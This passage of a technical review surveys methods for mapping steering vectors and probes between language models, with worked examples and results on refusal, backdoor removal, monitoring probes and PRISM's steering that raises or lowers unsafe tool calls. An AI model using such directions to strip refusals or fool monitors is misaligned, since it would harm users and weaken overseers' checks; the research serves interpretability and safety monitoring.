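Fine-tuning can weaken edits to a model's factual knowledge even when the edited weights don't change. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited 1,000 facts in Llama 2 by changing the weights of a few layers, then fine-tuned only the other layers. The success rate of the edits fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 91% after fine-tuning all the layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers changes each of them more, which disturbs the edits more.

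Confirming a steered behaviour therefore requires observing it when the model runs, not just finding the vector in the weights.

### Editing before or after fine-tuning

An edit can also protect a behaviour during later training. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA and applied ROSI either before or after fine-tuning.

| Order | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
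| Original model | 99.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 82.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then ROSI | 85.5 |
| ROSI, then fine-tuning | 98.6 |

Writing the direction into the weights before fine-tuning prevented almost all of the loss, while adding it afterwards recovered little. SPECTRA's larger gains after fine-tuning may come from its different formula or from its use of the original model's direction, since ROSI normally takes the direction from the model it edits, here the fine-tuned one. The ROSI figures come from one model and one dataset. Nobody has tested whether SPECTRA's edits survive another round of training.

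## How is a direction mapped into a model with different coordinates?

When the target model comes from a separate pretraining run or has a different width, researchers fit a map, usually a matrix, from the old model's activations to the target's and apply it to the old direction. The simplest map uses the same formula as direct standardization in spectroscopy. The others differ mainly in how much they may stretch or shrink the activations and in what they use as anchors.

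### The common procedure

With activations written as rows, most methods follow these steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model.
2. Run the same anchor prompts through both models and record the activations at those layers.
3. Subtract each model's average activation, and stack the centred activations as the rows of X for the source and Y for the target.
4. Find the matrix W that brings XW as close as possible to Y.
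5. Multiply the steering direction by W to get v′ = vW.
6. Set the steering strength again on the target.

Probes follow the separate transfer rule derived earlier, so they need the reverse map, from target to source.

Without centring, the difference between the two averages also affects W. Suppose the source activations are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding target activations are 11, 12 and 13. Both sets rise at the same rate, so W should be 1. Least squares without centring gives (1·11 + 2·12 + 3·13) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 5.3, which would make a mapped direction more than five times too long.

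To map a whole activation, the averages have to go back in:

x′ = (x − μ_source)W + μ_target

A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the averages cancel and only W remains. Chen and colleagues leave out the offset when they map a steering vector. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) write the mapped vector as Av + p, where A is the matrix and p the offset. The offset makes this formula unsuitable for a difference, because reversing v no longer reverses the result. If p is much longer than Av, all mapped vectors also point in nearly the same direction.

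A probe does need the averages, to correct its constant. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives the correction for a classifier that passes through a rotation. If the source probe scores an activation as w · x + b, and w′ is the rotated probe, the new constant is

b′ = b + w · μ_source − w′ · μ_target

### Choosing the anchors

Anchor prompts do not need labels or any mention of the behaviour. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to map probes for harmfulness and truthfulness. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used 3,000 photographs of neutral faces to map emotion vectors.

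The anchors should cover the token position that the direction comes from. Alpman and Altun put each sentence into the model's own chat template and read the last token. Chen and colleagues trained their maps on web text without special tokens, and they suspect this is why vectors computed at the end of a chat template transferred less well. The same problem could affect the refusal direction, which usually comes from a template token.

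If two models split text into different tokens, their activations can still be paired by averaging over each text's tokens, which gives one activation per text. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the highest value of each coordinate over the whole text. Unlike an average, this maximum does not rotate with the activations. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the maximum (1, 1). A 90-degree rotation turns the activations into (0, 1) and (−1, 0), whose maximum is (0, 1), but it turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1). So even if two models' activations differed by an exact rotation, their maxima would not match exactly under that rotation.

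### Matching layers when depths differ

The usual rule is to match layers at the same relative depth. In a model with L layers, numbered from 0, Alpman and Altun use layer round(0.6 × L) − 1. That is layer 21 in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and layer 28 in Gemma-4-12B, which has 48.

Terminal alignment counts back from the output instead. Layer 21 of Qwen3-4B is 14 layers before the last, so it would match layer 33 of Gemma-4-12B. This rule can cover every target layer only if the source model has at least as many layers as the target, according to *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026).

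Layers can also be matched by their activations. For a given source layer, Chen and colleagues chose the target layer with the highest average correlation under SVCCA, a method that drops low-variance patterns and finds the combinations of the rest that correlate best. This matched layer 20 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, which is at almost the same relative depth. Bello and colleagues recommend using similar relative depths, but for these two models they used layer 20 in both, which is about 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model.

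A layer with similar activations is not always the best place to steer. Tan and colleagues compared a Llama model with a Qwen model and found that steering Qwen worked best at layer 21, although Llama's best steering layer corresponds by relative depth to Qwen's layer 16. It therefore makes sense to try several layers around the match.

### Least squares

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, fit the matrix by ordinary least squares, without centring or an offset:

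W = (XᵀX)⁺XᵀY = X⁺Y

This is the formula for direct standardization, F = S⁺P, with source activations replacing the secondary spectra (S) and target activations replacing the primary spectra (P). Direct standardization is most similar to mapping target activations to the source model so that an old probe can be reused. Transferring a steering vector uses the same formula in the opposite direction, from source to target.

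Least squares assumes only a linear relation between the two models' activations, but it needs many anchors. With fewer anchors than dimensions, every mapped direction is a weighted sum of the target model's anchor activations, just as direct standardization turns every spectrum into a weighted sum of the standards.

This has an odd consequence when the anchors are the same contrasting texts that produced the steering vector, as in Huang and colleagues' main experiment. The difference of means is v = cX, where the row c gives each positive text a weight of 1/n, each negative text −1/n, and n is the number of texts in each class. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, and no text's activation is a combination of the others, then XX⁺ is the identity matrix and

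v′ = cXX⁺Y = cY

But cY is the target model's own difference of means, so applying the map gives the same result as refitting the direction on the target. Success in that case does not show that the models share a geometry. A map fitted on unrelated texts, which Huang and colleagues also tried, does test this.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds its penalty, λ, to the least-squares formula:

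W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The penalty shrinks some directions more than others. If the anchors have a sum of squares s² along one of their principal axes, ridge multiplies the least-squares result along that axis by

s² / (s² + λ)

A direction's components shrink most along axes where the anchors vary little and keep almost their full length where the anchors vary a lot. A direction with components along both kinds of axis therefore turns as well as shrinks.

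Neutral text can vary little along the axes that a behaviour depends on. In Alpman and Altun's experiment with 20,000 anchors, the quarter of principal axes with the most variance held 97.3% of the anchors' variance, but 39.6% of the squared length of a probe for the difficulty of math problems lay along the other axes. Ridge regression shrank components along the lowest-variance quarter of axes 7.1 times as much as those along the highest-variance quarter.

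Ridge can also run between principal components. Let the columns of P and Q hold the leading principal axes of the source and the target. The reduced activations are XP and YQ, and if B is the ridge matrix between them, the complete map is

W = PBQᵀ

Keeping the 200 leading components in each of two models of width 4,096 reduces the unknowns in the map between them from 16.8 million to 40,000. Some chemists similarly compress each instrument's spectra before fitting a correction. The method deletes any part of the direction outside the leading components, so it relies on the direction lying within them.

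### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the matrix R that brings XR closest to Y while RᵀR = I. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026), which aligns the layers of a network with those of a modified version, uses the standard solution:

1. Multiply the centred activations to get the cross-covariance matrix M = XᵀY.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and S contains the singular values.
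3. Leave out S: R = UVᵀ.

Leaving out S removes all the stretching. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses Procrustes to transfer fine-tuning weight changes from one model to another, partly because it prevents arbitrary rescaling of directions that the data determine poorly. Suppose the source anchors vary by 0.01 along some axis, and random differences in the target produce a matching variation of 0.05. Least squares would stretch that axis fivefold, while Procrustes would not stretch it.

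When the models have equal widths and there are enough anchors, R preserves all lengths and angles, so the read and write rules agree. When the widths differ, R can't preserve them all. For example, a map from 4,096 dimensions to 2,560 deletes at least 1,536 dimensions. Having too few anchors has a similar effect, because 600 centred anchors span at most 599 dimensions, and Alpman and Altun's map deletes any part of a direction outside that span.

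Procrustes also allows a single scale factor for the whole map. The best factor is the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of the squared entries of X. It changes the length of every mapped direction by the same proportion and does not change the angles between them.

Maps can be chained by multiplying their matrices, so a map from model A to model B and another from B to C give a map from A to C. Alpman and Altun built such chains from separate sets of anchors. They also mapped the same probe from several source models into a target model and averaged the results, so that errors specific to one source could partly cancel.

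### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the centred source anchors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The target model's activations are the source activations rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, so its anchors are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). The source direction (1, 0) should therefore become (0, 1) in the target.

For Procrustes, the cross-covariance matrix M has rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), and its singular values are 3 and 1. Setting both to 1 gives the matrix R with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is exactly the 90-degree turn. Ordinary least squares finds the same matrix because the example contains no noise.

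For ridge, XᵀX has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its principal axes are (1, 1), with a sum of squares of 3, and (1, −1), with a sum of squares of 1. A penalty of 1 multiplies them by 3/4 and 1/2. The direction (1, 0) consists of equal parts of both:

(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

After shrinking, this becomes

¾ · ½(1, 1) + ½ · ½(1, −1) = (0.625, 0.125)

and the 90-degree turn then gives (−0.125, 0.625).

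| Map | Where (1, 0) ends up | Angle from the correct direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0, 1) | 0° | 1 |
| Procrustes | (0, 1) | 0° | 1 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | (−0.125, 0.625) | 11° | 0.64 |
| Ridge on the first principal component only, penalty 1 | (−0.375, 0.375) | 45° | 0.53 |

Dividing a mapped vector by its length corrects the last column but not the angle. The error also depends on which direction is mapped. Ridge would shorten (1, 1) to 3/4 of its length without turning it away from the correct direction, because (1, 1) lies along a single principal axis.

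This example favours Procrustes because the target is a rotation of the source. Suppose instead that the target keeps the first coordinate the same and doubles the second. Least squares again finds the exact map, but Procrustes has to approximate the stretch with a rotation, so it turns (1, 0) by 9 degrees when it should not turn it. Which method is better depends on whether the uneven stretching in the data is a real difference between the models or an effect of noise and unrepresentative anchors.

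### An affine map and a theory behind it

Bello and colleagues propose a reason why such maps should exist. On their hypothesis, models that share a tokenizer and training data learn features from one universal set, and each model stores a lower-dimensional projection of that set. An affine map, meaning a matrix plus an offset, then connects their activations:

x_target ≈ A x_source + p

Activations are column vectors here. If P and Q are the matrices that project the universal space into the source and the target, then the map is A = QP⁺. It reconstructs the universal features from the source activation and projects them into the target.

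The map can recover only information that the source model stores. Suppose the universal space has three coordinates, the source stores the first and second, and the target stores the second and third. The map can carry over the second coordinate, but it can predict the third only as far as the third correlates with the first two. The argument also assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength at the chosen layers.

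As evidence, Bello and colleagues fitted a matrix between the feature directions of two sparse autoencoders, one for Gemma-2-9B and one for Gemma-2-2B, each with 16,384 features. The error had a norm of about 114. That is less convincing than it looks. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the norm of the whole set is √16,384 = 128. A matrix with 3,584 inputs would fit part of any 16,384 random directions by chance, leaving an error of

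128 × √(1 − 3,584 / 16,384) = 113

So the fit is about as good as chance. Bello and colleagues found much larger errors for random matrices, but that comparison is informative only if the random entries were as small as the real ones. The steering tests are better evidence for the hypothesis.

Bello and colleagues trained the map by gradient descent on 10 million tokens, which provide many more anchors than the 600 sentences above. That is enough data for ordinary least squares, although directions that rarely vary in the text remain hard to fit.

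### Stitching layers

A stitching layer is an affine map that lets a computation start in one model and finish in another. Chen and colleagues train one map up, from the smaller model to the larger, and one down at the same time. For matching activations x and y, they minimize

|up(x) − y|² + |down(y) − x|² + |down(up(x)) − x|² + |up(down(y)) − y|²

The first two terms are ordinary regression errors, like those in direct standardization. The last two penalize the maps for failing to undo each other. The final term generally can't reach zero, because mapping into the smaller model and back loses dimensions.

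### Maps fitted on the vocabulary

Some maps can be fitted without prompts. A language model has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it compares the final activation with these vectors to score possible next tokens. Emb2Emb, the method in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025), samples 100,000 tokens shared by two models and fits a least-squares matrix between their unembedding vectors. It then applies this matrix to steering vectors from the middle layers.

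Emb2Emb requires a shared tokenizer, and it assumes that the relation between the unembedding vectors also holds inside the model. The first step is to check whether the vocabularies have a similar geometry by comparing the cosine similarities between pairs of tokens in each model. These similarities agreed well for the unembeddings of the Llama 3 models but less well within the Gemma 2 family.

The method can also map steering vectors incorrectly. An unembedding vector, like a probe, produces a score through a dot product with an activation, so a map between unembedding vectors follows the probe rule. Applying that map to a steering vector gives the correct direction only if the models differ by a rotation and uniform scaling. Even then the length may be wrong, because a model with larger activations can produce the same scores with smaller unembedding vectors.

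*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also uses concepts instead of prompts as anchors. It computes one vector per concept in each model, fits a Procrustes map on some of the concepts, and tests the map on others.

### Describing an activation by its angles to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. They replace an activation with a list of its angles to the anchor activations in the same model. For anchor aₖ, the entry is

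rₖ = arccos(x · aₖ / (|x| |aₖ|))

In the worked example, the source activation (1, 0) makes angles of 0, 90 and 135 degrees with the three anchors. After the 90-degree turn, the target activation (0, 1) makes the same angles with the target's anchors. A probe trained on these lists of angles from one model can therefore run on lists from another, even if the models' widths differ.

The angles stay the same under a rotation or a uniform change of scale, but not if one model stretches some directions more than others. They also change if the activations shift, so centring matters here too.

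*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, which removes the need to match layers. Layers with large activations then dominate the result. Alpman and Altun reduced this problem by first scaling each layer's activations to the same length.

Direct standardization has no close counterpart to this approach, because it reconstructs the old instrument's spectrum. The approach suits only probes, because a list of angles describing an activation does not provide a vector to add to the target's residual stream.

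### Shared dictionaries

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for two models. Each shared feature has one direction in the source, dᵢ, and another in the target, dᵢ′, so the features work like entries in a bilingual dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, translate a steering vector by finding the shared features most similar to it in the source and averaging their target directions, with the cosine similarities as weights:

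v′ ∝ cos(v, d₁) d₁′ + cos(v, d₂) d₂′ + …

The formula is exact if the chosen features are at right angles to one another and together make up the vector, but features that overlap count twice. Suppose the target again turns everything by 90 degrees, and the features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Translating (1, 0) gives

1 · (0, 1) + 0.8 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 1.64)

which is 16 degrees from the correct direction, (0, 1).

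Spectral space transformation in chemistry also replaces patterns from one instrument with their counterparts from another, but it uses far fewer patterns than a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B has 131,072 features and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations. For the three persona vectors they translated, the most similar feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 to 0.38, so the translations had to combine many features that each resembled the original only slightly.

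### Maps between many layers

A target layer may not correspond to any single source layer. Bello and colleagues suggest predicting it from all of them:

x_target, layer l = A₁ x₁ + A₂ x₂ + … + b

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations at the source's layers. They did not train this map, because it needs a separate large matrix for every pair of layers.

Sudakov and colleagues reduce the cost by separating the choice of layers from the change of coordinates. Their method, MATCHA, puts a prompt's source activations into a matrix H with one row per layer and computes

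H̃ = C(H) H
Z = H̃W
output = Z + f(Z)

C(H) gives each source layer's weight in each target layer, W is a single matrix that all layers share, and f is a small neural network. For example, a target layer might combine 20% of source layer 17, 50% of layer 18 and 30% of layer 19. The weights depend on the prompt. After training, the weights roughly followed relative depth, but each target layer used several neighboring source layers. This resembles the window in piecewise direct standardization, except that it runs across layers, which do have a natural order, rather than coordinates.

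Because MATCHA is not linear, it cannot turn a steering vector into one fixed vector for another model. Sudakov and colleagues instead translate each activation of the model they want to steer into the coordinates of the model the vector came from, add the vector there, and translate the resulting change back. This requires two trained maps, and the change applied to the steered model can differ from prompt to prompt.

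### Setting the strength again

A mapped vector needs a new steering strength because activations differ in size between models. Scaling the push in proportion to the activations gives a starting value:

new strength = old strength × (typical target length / typical source length)

when both vectors have length 1. With the activation lengths that Bhandari and Wade measured, Mistral's upper limit of 4 would become 4 × 403 / 10 = 161 in Gemma, the same order of magnitude as Gemma's actual limit of 200.

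The map can also change the vector's length, as ridge did in the worked example. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* therefore scales mapped vectors to a standard length before steering. Puri and colleagues instead rescale the activation to its original length after adding the vector. This prevents very large activations, but it also shrinks the rest of the activation when the added vector is large.

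Chen and colleagues scale the mapped vector to length 1, then shift each activation along it until its score matches the average for texts that show the behaviour, as Stolfo and colleagues did within one model. They recompute that average in the target model by running examples of the behaviour through it. Anyone with these examples and others that lack the behaviour could also refit the direction from scratch.

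None of these rules guarantees the same effect, because the later layers of two models can respond differently to pushes of the same relative size. Huang and colleagues set some steering strengths by hand. The matched-effect comparison used for quantized models is more systematic because it chooses the strength based on the target's measured behaviour.

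## How well do mapped directions monitor and steer the target model?

Mapped probes usually work well when they detect a property of the text, such as whether a request is unsafe. In most tests, they keep more than 80% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the target model. Mapped steering vectors are less predictable. Some steer as well as the target's own vectors, while others do almost nothing. The results depend heavily on whether the anchor prompts resemble the texts the direction is applied to.

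### Probes carried between six models

Alpman and Altun tested mapped probes on six chat models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which form 30 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair they fitted a Procrustes map on 600 neutral sentences, mapped the source model's probes into the target, and compared them with probes trained on the target's own labeled activations:

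share kept = (AUROC of the mapped probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

The table shows their results for the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. The first three columns of numbers are for difference-of-means probes, and the last is for logistic regression probes.

| Task | Target's own probe | Mapped probe | Share kept | Mapped logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (conversations) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
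| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| MATH-500 (problem difficulty) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| TruthfulQA (true statements) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 75% | 0.62 |

The 18 pairs that include Llama or OLMo gave similar results, with 87–99% kept on the first four tasks.

The share of above-chance AUROC that a mapped probe keeps makes losses look small when both probes are nearly perfect. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and the mapped probe has 0.93, the mapped probe keeps 90% of the above-chance AUROC, but for bell-shaped scores d′ falls from 2.9 to 2.1, a loss of 28%. Sadeghi and Becker reported that truthfulness and sentiment probes mapped between three models kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC but only 65–79% of d′.

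The sycophancy probe predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user, so the correct label depends on the model. Over all 300 prompts, Alpman and Altun attributed 31% of the difference-of-means probe's loss to differences between the models' labels and 69% to the direction. On a subset of prompts that the models shared, label differences explained 98% of the loss, and the models' labels agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.26). A better map could correct the direction, but it would not make the labels agree. These results come from only 32 claims and four models.

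Some other failures have little to do with the map. Mapped probes trained on short prompts had an AUROC of only 0.72–0.76 when detecting malicious instructions in 4,000-token documents, but the target's own probes, also trained on short prompts, reached only 0.77.

### Why the simplest probe transfers best

The difference of means did as well as logistic regression on hh-rlhf and better on the other tasks in the table. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the classes in the source model, and that direction can depend on coordinates that hardly vary within each class. These coordinates help in the source model but tend to match poorly across models.

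The probe that best separates two classes in the source model can do worse in the target than a simple difference of means. In an invented example, the source class means differ by (4, 0.5), and the two coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 within each class. The best probe divides each difference by the coordinate's variance, which gives (4/4, 0.5/0.01) = (1, 50). Its d′ is 5.4, compared with 2.0 for the difference of means. If the second coordinate no longer differs between the classes in the target, the probe's d′ drops to 0.7, while that of the difference of means stays at 2.0.

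Alpman and Altun tested this explanation by moving gradually from a probe that divides by the variances to the plain difference of means. On the 12 Qwen and Gemma pairs, the mapped probes improved at every step on all four main tasks. On TruthfulQA, their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.82. The last step lowered the AUROC of the target's own probe from 0.93 to 0.87 but slightly raised the mapped probe's, so the best probe for one model is not always the best to transfer.

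More training data can also make transfer worse. With a probe close to the variance-dividing end, a larger TruthfulQA training set raised AUROC within a model from 0.83 to 0.89, but AUROC after mapping fell from 0.72 to 0.62 because the probe had learned more that was specific to the source model.

The difference of means was not the best method on every task. Alpman and Altun trained probes on one collection of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions, and tested them on another. Mapped logistic probes scored 0.835, and mapped difference-of-means probes scored 0.781.

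### A closer fit to the anchors can make a probe worse

In Alpman and Altun's comparison, the map that predicted the target's activations least accurately transferred probes best. With 20,000 neutral anchors, Procrustes with a scale factor explained 41% of the variation in held-out activations, while ridge regression and three more flexible maps explained 58–66%. Procrustes's average AUROC on the four main tasks, taken as the median over pairs, was 0.88 with 600 anchors and 0.89 with 20,000. The other maps reached 0.81–0.85 with 600 anchors.

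The flexible maps gain most of their accuracy on axes where neutral text varies a lot. Ridge regression shrinks the other axes heavily, but a probe may need them. With 20,000 anchors, probes mapped by Procrustes had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 with the target's own probes, compared with 0.07–0.14 for the flexible maps.

The choice of anchor texts can matter more than their number. Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 neutral sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages. This raised the logistic probes' AUROC on the second collection of prompt injections from 0.835 to 0.944, a larger gain than 5,000 neutral sentences gave. The mixture made little difference on the four main tasks, but unlabeled texts from the task itself raised the average from 0.88 to 0.90.

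Ridge regression also seems to work as well as Procrustes when the anchors match the task. When Alpman and Altun used it to predict the source probe's score directly from the target's activations, it did worse than Procrustes with neutral anchors but equally well with anchors from the task.

### How many labels does a mapped probe save?

A mapped probe is worth using only if it saves work on the target model. Alpman and Altun therefore counted how many labeled examples a new probe trained on the target would need to match the mapped one. The new probe needed more examples to match an average of mapped probes from several source models than to match a single mapped probe.

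| Task | Labels needed to match one source model | Labels needed to match the average of several |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | At most 4 | 6 |
| hh-rlhf | 19 | More than 64 |
| TruthfulQA | 21 | 27 |
| MATH-500 | 57 | More than 64 |

These numbers are small, and Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe whenever the original labeled texts are available. Mapping is useful when someone has deleted those texts or cannot share them.

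Averaging removed 38–46% of the remaining gap to the target's own probe on XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500. The gaps were small, so this raised AUROC by only 0.006–0.018. Most of the gain came from adding a second model family, and a third added little.

### Comparing angles instead of fitting a map

Probes can also be transferred between models using relative representations, which describe each activation by its angles to a set of anchors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos found that the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average, though the percentage varied by task.

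| Task | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, correct answer | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| MMLU, correct answer | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA, correct answer | 0.891 | 0.725 |
| BeaverTails, unsafe response | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat, unsafe response | 0.875 | 0.836 |

The first three rows show the versions with two answer options, averaged over source models. For the last two rows, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that transferred best among the other models, without using the target's labels. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probes kept only 58% of the above-chance AUROC, although probes trained on the target detected the answer well. TruthfulQA was also the weakest of Alpman and Altun's four main tasks.

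Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes with the relative method on their own tasks, and Procrustes did better by 0.11 AUROC with logistic probes and by 0.19 with difference-of-means probes. The comparison may favor Procrustes, because Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the task's own training data, while Alpman and Altun normally used neutral sentences. Procrustes also takes much less compute, because it reads one layer and computes one dot product, while the relative method reads every layer and compares the result with every anchor.

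### Steering works when the anchors cover the direction

Sadeghi and Becker tested steering and monitoring on the same pairs of models, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia text. When steering strengths were set to disturb neutral text equally, a mapped difference-of-means direction had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. In 11 of 12 cases, each a pair of models and a concept, this share was lower than the share of above-chance AUROC that mapped probes kept. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance.

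A larger experiment suggests that much of this loss comes from the anchors. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted ridge maps between 11 chat models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, which form 110 ordered pairs. They added mapped refusal directions to see whether the target would refuse harmless prompts, and measured

recovery = (refusals with the mapped vector − refusals without steering) / (refusals with the target's own vector − refusals without steering)

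They also mapped a sentiment probe and a direction that scores possible answers to a question by how correct they are. The table shows recovery for refusal and for accuracy in choosing answers. For the sentiment probe, it shows accuracy instead of recovery. The target's own sentiment probes were 89.5% accurate on average.

| Anchors | Refusal steering | Answers, ARC | Answers, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
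|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus unlabeled texts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same plus similar texts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Math problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

A negative recovery means that answers chosen using the direction were less accurate than those the model chose without it. The random directions serve as a control, because a strong push in any direction can change a model's behaviour. They caused almost no refusals here, so the effect was specific to the mapped refusal direction.

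For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised recovery to 102%. Model size and family then made little difference. For example, a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered the 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery.

Anchors must match the format of the text the direction is applied to, as well as its subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a set of science exam questions, but recovery on ARC was only 16% because the direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, and the anchors contained only questions.

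Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into a coverage score, which is the share of a direction's length that remains after ridge regression shrinks it. In the previous section's worked example, ridge shrank the direction (1, 0) to a length of 0.64, so its coverage is 0.64. Computing the score requires no labels from the target. Refusal directions with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

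High coverage is enough only if the two models' activations are linearly related in the region the anchors cover. With a fixed set of anchors, the coverage score also did not predict which pairs of models would work best. To predict this, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations with mapped ones on ordinary text and measured how much its predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised refusal recovery with the ordinary anchors from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight gave 80%.

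Mapping saved almost no work for refusal, because a direction refitted on the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97% of the effect of the target's full refusal direction. Mapping was more useful for sentiment. With ten unlabeled reviews added to the anchors, the mapped probe was 3.6 points less accurate than the target's own full probe, compared with 12.7 points for a new probe trained on ten labeled reviews.

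Coverage may also explain why steering a model's language transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues mapped language vectors between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, using maps trained on web text. In two tests involving Bulgarian and Czech, the 2B model's own vectors succeeded 31% and 42% of the time, compared with 1% and 2% for vectors mapped from the 9B model. Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. Rare languages would have given the maps few examples to learn from, but Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

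### Other comparisons with the target's own vectors

Several smaller studies also found that mapped vectors can steer. Puri and colleagues compared Procrustes-mapped concept vectors with vectors computed in the target. Averaged over layers, the mapped vectors scored 5.6 points lower on faithfulness, the study's measure of steering success, but they scored higher at one layer. *VERS* (2026) mapped a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion. The mapped direction shortened the models' reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size, with the steering strength tuned separately for each model.

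Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, mapped vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In a post about the work, they reported that 96% of the steering vectors transferred and that steering made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained its maps on data from each task, which would give good coverage, and used models of at most 3 billion parameters. Sudakov and colleagues found that the success of mapped refusal vectors varied widely with the pair of models and the mapping method.

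Agarwal (2026) tested 20 ordered pairs of models and reported win rates of 71.0% for mapped vectors, 68.0% for the target model's own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The mapped vectors' lead was not statistically significant. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, points out that the 71.0% uses the best positive strength for each pair, and that at one fixed strength the same method barely changed the average score (−0.004).

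Choosing the best strength after seeing the results makes any method look better. If a vector has no effect and each strength independently has an even chance of appearing to help, the best of four will appear to help in 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94% of cases. In Agarwal's experiment, the number of usable strengths ranged from one to four depending on the model and method, so some benefited more from this choice than others. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that mapped vectors work, let alone that they work better than native ones.

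Comparing a mapped direction with random ones can reveal a similar problem. Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment by Syed (2026) that mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

### Directions for unsafe tool calls

Steering can also affect what a model does with software tools, such as filtering job applications or changing system settings. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction from the difference in activations between requests that led to more and fewer unsafe tool calls. It mapped the direction from three smaller models into larger ones of the same families, using only benign requests as anchors, and chose the steering strength separately for each target. A language model judged 800 responses per condition.

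The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of responses with an unsafe call. Tests for an increase used a system prompt with an instruction to refuse unethical requests, while tests for a decrease used a neutral system prompt.

| Source and target | Increase, mapped direction | Increase, target's own direction | Decrease, mapped direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 | Not tested |
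| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 | 35.2 |

Bonás and colleagues did not test whether steering could reduce the relevant calls in Qwen because Qwen made none on the requests they used to choose the steering strength. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by −2.8 to +1.2 points across all their interventions, partly because they had excluded strengths that reduced it by more than 5 points in earlier tests.

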